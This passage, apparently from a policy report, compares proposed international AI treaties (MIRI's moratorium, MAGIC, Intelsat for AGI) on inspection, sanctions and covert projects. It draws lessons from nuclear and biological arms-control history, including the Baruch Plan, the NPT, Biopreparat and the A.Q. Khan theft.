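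MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections once someone raises a suspicion. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to run a covert project, could each veto inspections of their own territory. They would have to rely on their own spies to watch each other, as the draft directs.

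Every plan needs this detective work, but a covert project would gain more under some plans than others. During a moratorium, a small secret project that improved on the best existing models would have the best AI in the world. If an exclusive project kept advancing, a small rival might never catch up, so governments would have less reason to try. This is an advantage of Intelsat for AGI, but not of MAGIC while it waited for a proof of safety. It would deter only cheats who want power over others, and would not protect against one who built a misaligned superintelligence by accident.

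### Sanctions and force

MIRI's draft says the most about what happens to countries that cheat, and parts of it are alarming. A suspected member would have five days to explain itself. If the explanation was inadequate, the Executive Council could demand more monitoring, order the member to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, governments could take "Protective Actions", which include hacking to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and destroying data centres by military force. They could take these actions against any country, whether or not it had signed. The attacker would have to explain its purpose and say what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government.

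A government could attack without first getting the council's permission. The council would review the attack afterwards, but either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a country outside the agreement, which is the most likely target. Under the draft, anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A training run half the size of DeepSeek-R1's could therefore be grounds for an attack, though any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate.

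Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think the agreement depends on deterrence. Some governments may believe that superintelligence would benefit them, and they need to expect that others will stop them from building it. As a precedent, the draft cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking the kind of war that an AI agreement is supposed to prevent.

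Enforcement against the two leading powers would therefore depend on weaker pressures. Finke assumes that the parties could not shut down one another's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or build the data centres in third countries that could confiscate the chips. New chips could also be designed to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. If a country left the agreement, any of these measures would make it easier to halt its AI development without attacking it.

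The exclusive projects have milder penalties. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* leaves out detailed enforcement rules and proposes only export controls against countries that stay out or break the rules. Under Intelsat for AGI, offenders would lose their share of the profits and all AI-related trade. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would accept either penalty. If the members of an exclusive project were determined to keep their monopoly, they would face the same choice between using force and giving in that MIRI's draft describes more explicitly.

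### What an exempt laboratory changes

The table compares the parts of enforcement in which the plans differ most.

| | MIRI's moratorium | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips needed to break the limit in two years | 16 | 16 | 16,000 |
| Who may train above the limit | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | MAGIC | The project and members with its approval |
| Response to better algorithms | Bans some research and can lower the limits | Lowers the limit | Can change the limit |
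| Main rewards for joining | Security and monitored use of AI chips | Scientific and economic benefits | Profits, votes and access to frontier chips |
| Harshest penalty | Military force | Export controls | Exclusion from AI-related trade |

A moratorium gives inspectors the simplest rule, because anyone they find training a very large general-purpose model is almost certainly breaking it. Under an exclusive project, the same training would be legal at some sites and illegal at others. Intelsat for AGI also exempts models that cannot meaningfully automate AI research. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so inspectors would often have to guess whether a model qualifies.

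An exclusive project could employ the experts best able to run a covert project, and MAGIC would bar them from similar work after they left. A moratorium would put them out of their jobs, but governments could pay them to do something else, as they did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year, a sixteenth of what Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Money is therefore not much of an obstacle, though some researchers would care more about the work than the salary.

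The project's greatest weakness is that its discoveries could leak. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* admits that even the consortium's safety research could be dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, MAGIC might learn to get today's abilities from much smaller models, and someone could use the same technique to make the largest models far more capable. If a leaked discovery cut the computing needed tenfold, sixteen hidden chips could do in ten weeks what had taken them two years, and inspectors everywhere would have to look for clusters a tenth as large. MAGIC would vet research before sharing it and threaten leakers with prison. But an algorithm can be short enough for a researcher to remember, so these precautions would have to work every time.

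Idle chips are a smaller problem for a moratorium than idle experts, because many chips would go on running existing models. But those chips could quickly return to training. A government that seized a data centre with 100,000 chips could train past MIRI's limit in three hours and past Intelsat for AGI's limit in four months. Scher and colleagues considered a plan to destroy the chips and the factories. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI. An exclusive project could not choose this option, because it needs the chips for its own work.

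Both plans can reward countries for joining, but the project could offer more. Intelsat for AGI would reserve 10% of the project's shares for countries that respected its limits, with half split equally among them and half by population. Under MIRI's draft, the main material reward is permission to own AI chips, which outsiders would struggle to buy. That might be enough for a country that mostly wants to use AI, but it would be less attractive to one that hopes to lead in AI.

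### If a major power stays out

A small country that refused to join would be a manageable problem under either plan. The members could cut off its supply of chips, stop renting it computing power and threaten sanctions. Without advanced chip factories, it would have to rely on smuggling and on the chips it already owned, which typically last only a few years.

The United States could make either plan fail by staying out, since it is home to five of the ten leading companies and the main designer of AI chips. If China refused to join, export controls would slow it down but not stop it, because it has its own chips and factories. It also has nuclear weapons, so the other members could not credibly threaten to attack.

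Under a moratorium, the members would then lose their lead in seven or eight months, or somewhat longer if chip controls worked well. They would have to choose between resuming development and letting China overtake them. Finke's withdrawal clause is meant for a situation like this, but it assumes the outsider starts well behind, which China would not.

While MAGIC waited for proof of safety, a Chinese developer with lower standards could overtake it as easily as it could overtake developers bound by a moratorium. Intelsat for AGI would cope better, because China is not one of its founders and it would keep building whether or not China joined. But it would be racing five Chinese companies, and could slow down only while its lead lasted.

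## Ownership or inspection: the atomic energy plans of 1946 and after

The idea that a ban is easier to police if it exempts one laboratory is older than AI. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American experts concluded that inspectors could not control atomic energy while countries developed it for themselves. They wanted an international authority to do all the dangerous work.

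Nobody ever tried the experts' plan, but governments later tried inspection without ownership, a ban without inspection, and shared ownership without a monopoly. The results test parts of the experts' argument.

### Why the experts rejected inspection

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study how to control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the only nuclear physicist among them. The consultants wrote what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

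In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first looked for a way to make inspection work. They considered a treaty that would let countries mine uranium and run reactors if they promised not to make bombs. They unanimously decided that it would fail because the steps towards a power station and a bomb are mostly the same, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended.

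Inspection would also need a huge staff. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the workers as well as the instruments. Few good scientists would want to spend a career looking for signs of bad faith, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

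The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under licence. The argument for policing by ownership runs as follows:

1. When countries may lawfully run mines and reactors, inspectors have to detect a forbidden purpose.
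2. A purpose is easier to hide than a mine or a reactor.
3. If only the Authority may run them, anyone else's mine or reactor is illegal whatever it is for.
4. Inspectors then need only find it, and its existence is a "red light".
5. The Authority's staff would know what to look for, because they would do the same work themselves.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why the red light matters. Suppose a country lawfully runs 20 reactors and diverts plutonium from one. Inspectors have a 90% chance of catching the diversion and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each honest reactor. On average they will raise 0.9 true alarms and 0.95 false ones, so an accused government can plausibly say that the inspectors are mistaken. It would not have that excuse if it were barred from running any reactors.

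But the first four steps do not require the Authority to run anything, and a ban on everyone would give the same red-light warning. Barnard and colleagues considered a ban and rejected it because they thought nobody could suppress curiosity, they wanted atomic power and medicine, and they thought it dangerous not to know what weapons were possible. For policing, then, ownership is better than a complete ban only because of the fifth step.

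### The red light for AI

The red-light argument supports a moratorium and an exclusive project equally, because both would forbid national frontier training. It favours either one over a system in which countries may train frontier models as long as they promise to use them safely.

The signal would also be weaker for AI, because inspectors under either plan would still have to tell lawful computing from unlawful in declared data centres. Under MIRI's draft, though, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 chips would be a violation in itself, like a secret uranium mine.

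An authority could avoid some of that work by owning every large cluster and renting out computing time. The Atomic Development Authority would have done something similar with reactor fuel, leasing it to countries on condition that its staff could visit. This was fairly easy to imagine in 1946 because the US government owned the American plants, whereas private companies own most AI chips. At the 2025 price of an H100, buying the 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts would cost more than $600 billion. Neither MAGIC nor MIRI's draft proposes that an authority own every large cluster.

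The fifth step is a better argument for an exclusive project. After ten years without frontier research, a moratorium's inspectors might not recognise a new training method that needed unfamiliar hardware, whereas MAGIC's researchers might already have invented it.

However, the Authority could have studied explosives without much risk of destroying the world by accident. An AI laboratory that built ever more capable models to learn what cheats might do could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what the 1946 plans can teach about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think nuclear accidents are probably easier to manage than AI accidents, because bombs and power stations are not intelligent systems that adapt.

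### Where to draw the line

Barnard and colleagues did not want the Authority to own everything. They considered small research reactors safe, as well as power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with something that made it useless for bombs. They thought a country that seized the fuel from one such power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

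Within two weeks of the plan's publication, public questions had led the government to gather leading Manhattan Project scientists to review how much safety denaturing gave, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. That is right for plutonium, since even the mixture from an ordinary power reactor can make a bomb, but it is too strong a claim for uranium. Fuel with only a few per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that uranium bombs need, cannot explode until someone enriches it further.

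Oppenheimer and his colleagues knew more about bombs than almost anyone, and they still misplaced the line between safe and dangerous for one of the two materials that mattered. People who draw a line for AI know much less. Physicists could calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Barnard and colleagues expected the line to move and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it. MAGIC and MIRI's technical body would also keep reviewing their thresholds.

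They also worried about seizure. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country it stood in, so they would have spread plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs and would not be at a disadvantage.

Sharing out the Authority's plants among countries would have kept a balance of power, but it would also have given many more countries a shortcut to a bomb. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make one, but only 12 months if it seized one of the plants. Intelsat for AGI would likewise put half the project's data centres outside the United States. If the project collapsed, its members could all start training at once from roughly equal positions. Equality might deter a nuclear attack, but it would not make a superintelligence built in a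 hurry any safer.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no Security Council member should be able to veto it.

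Much of the argument was about the veto. Delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The veto probably mattered less than either side thought. As critics pointed out at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war whether or not the Security Council had voted.

The order of events mattered more. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system of control was working. Long before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process after giving up very little.

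Even discussing the plan was risky for the Americans, because other governments needed certain facts to judge it. Acheson's committee estimated that those facts could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June 1946 by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy existing stocks within three months and, within six, pass laws to punish violators, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone had a reliable way to check the Soviet Union.

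Gromyko later said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, though the Soviet Union could veto them. He thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between countries could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

Neither side changed its position. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

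### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials believed their monopoly would last for years. However the agreement was drafted, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet Union.

The Soviet fear was reasonable. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs and very little idea of where to drop them, and inspectors would have supplied the targets.

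A list of Chinese data centres would raise the same fear in Beijing, particularly under MIRI's draft, which allows members to destroy data centres as a last resort. The balance of power is more favourable now, however. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier to find if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. The United States had a bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but it leads China in AI by only seven or eight months. The two governments could stop large training runs on the same day, so neither would have to disarm first. They would still have to agree on whose data centres to open to inspectors first.

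Other differences are less encouraging. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead AI and would lobby against losing their business. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that the danger of an AI accident is subtler and depends more on theory, so leaders may find it harder to take seriously.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. One failed negotiation is weak evidence for this, especially since it failed for so many reasons. But governments did eventually accept partial enforcement.

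### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection without ownership

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any and to let IAEA inspectors check that they had not. These members could still run their own reactors and enrichment plants, which is close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had called hopeless.

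The agency works like an auditor. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and look for anything missing. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and if it is ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month.

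Inspection has worked better than the consultants of 1946 expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American allies had less need of their own bombs and many countries found them too expensive. Inspectors have also handled some hard cases well. After South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency was able to check the country's account of its nuclear material. In early 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own searches later confirmed the agency's finding.

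The agency's worst failure was also in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly, but only to check material that Iraq had declared. The agency then drew up stronger rules, which let inspectors visit more places and test dust for traces of undeclared work, but each country decides whether to accept them.

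In North Korea, enforcement failed even though detection worked. In 1992, samples showed that the country had probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, eventually left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

AI inspectors could copy some of this. Private companies own many of the reactors that the agency inspects, so private ownership need not keep inspectors out. Fear of nuclear war also led governments to accept a degree of international control that, Finke points out, no voluntary agreement had achieved before.

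The auditing would carry over to chips, but not to models. An audit can reveal stolen plutonium because less of it is left in the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the count is still correct. Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed quantity to look for. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be no more dangerous in ten years, but better algorithms could make a training run with the same amount of computing far more dangerous.

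### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. It is the closest thing to a trial of Gromyko's approach, in which governments ban the weapons and largely trust one another to comply.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not demand an inspection. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik,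 the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

The convention made the problem worse by defining a weapon partly by its purpose. Countries may keep dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful research, and a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax. Barnard and colleagues had warned about this in 1946. They had also warned that suspicion would encourage cheating. The United States ended its programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their old sites in 1991.

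A treaty that merely banned "dangerous AI" would have the same weakness. A compute threshold is better because inspectors can apply it without asking what a model is for. MIRI's draft loses part of this advantage by exempting some large training runs for medicine and self-driving vehicles, because inspectors must then check that the exempted models are really for those uses.

Biopreparat also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. In the earlier example, each member of a covert project had a 1% chance per year of reporting it. If Biopreparat employed 20,000 people on average over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it produced one decisive informant in 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 staff would have less than one chance in a thousand of exposure each year. This estimate is too pessimistic for most countries, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel and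 many of the staff did not know what their work was for. But a government running a covert AI project could also restrict its staff's travel and divide up the work so that few of them knew its purpose.

Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies would have similar but stronger objections, because a stolen algorithm is easier to use than a stolen manufacturing process.

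Physical evidence should be easier to find for AI than for biological weapons. A laboratory that grows anthrax can fit inside an ordinary building and use little electricity, but a large data centre cannot. That difference will shrink as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

### Urenco: shared ownership and a stolen design

In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop gas centrifuges together, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Their joint company, Urenco, became one of the world's main suppliers of reactor fuel, and the three governments supervise it together. None has used the partnership to build a bomb, though Britain already had nuclear weapons.

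Urenco was never a monopoly, since the United States, the Soviet Union and France enriched uranium separately. It therefore resembles a "CERN for AI" more than MAGIC. It is a fair test of whether partners can keep a shared technology secret, and Urenco's partners failed to do so within a few years.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and warned his superiors. The company moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975, but he left for Pakistan that December with centrifuge designs and a list of firms that made the parts. Pakistan used the designs and the list to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

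The theft took only one employee of one supplier, not a dishonest government inside the partnership. An international AI project would also have contractors, such as firms that maintain its data centres or supply its training data, and every extra member country would bring more.

Pakistan still needed roughly a decade to turn the designs into enough uranium for a bomb. It had to buy special steel, valves and electrical equipment, mostly from Western companies, and governments could have blocked more of those sales than they did. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it and could start within days. A stolen algorithm would fall in between, because the thief would still have to train a model.

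Centrifuges also make it hard to separate safe work from dangerous work, because the same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material. Enriching uranium for a reactor takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Inspectors can at least measure how enriched the uranium is, but they have no comparable measurement for an AI model.

Urenco's partners have since found a safer way to share. When centrifuge plants opened in the United States and France, the hosts received the machines as "black boxes", which they could run without access to the design. An AI project could similarly keep its models' weights and let members use the models remotely. This would protect the weights from dishonest members, but the staff and suppliers who built the system would still have to know how it worked.
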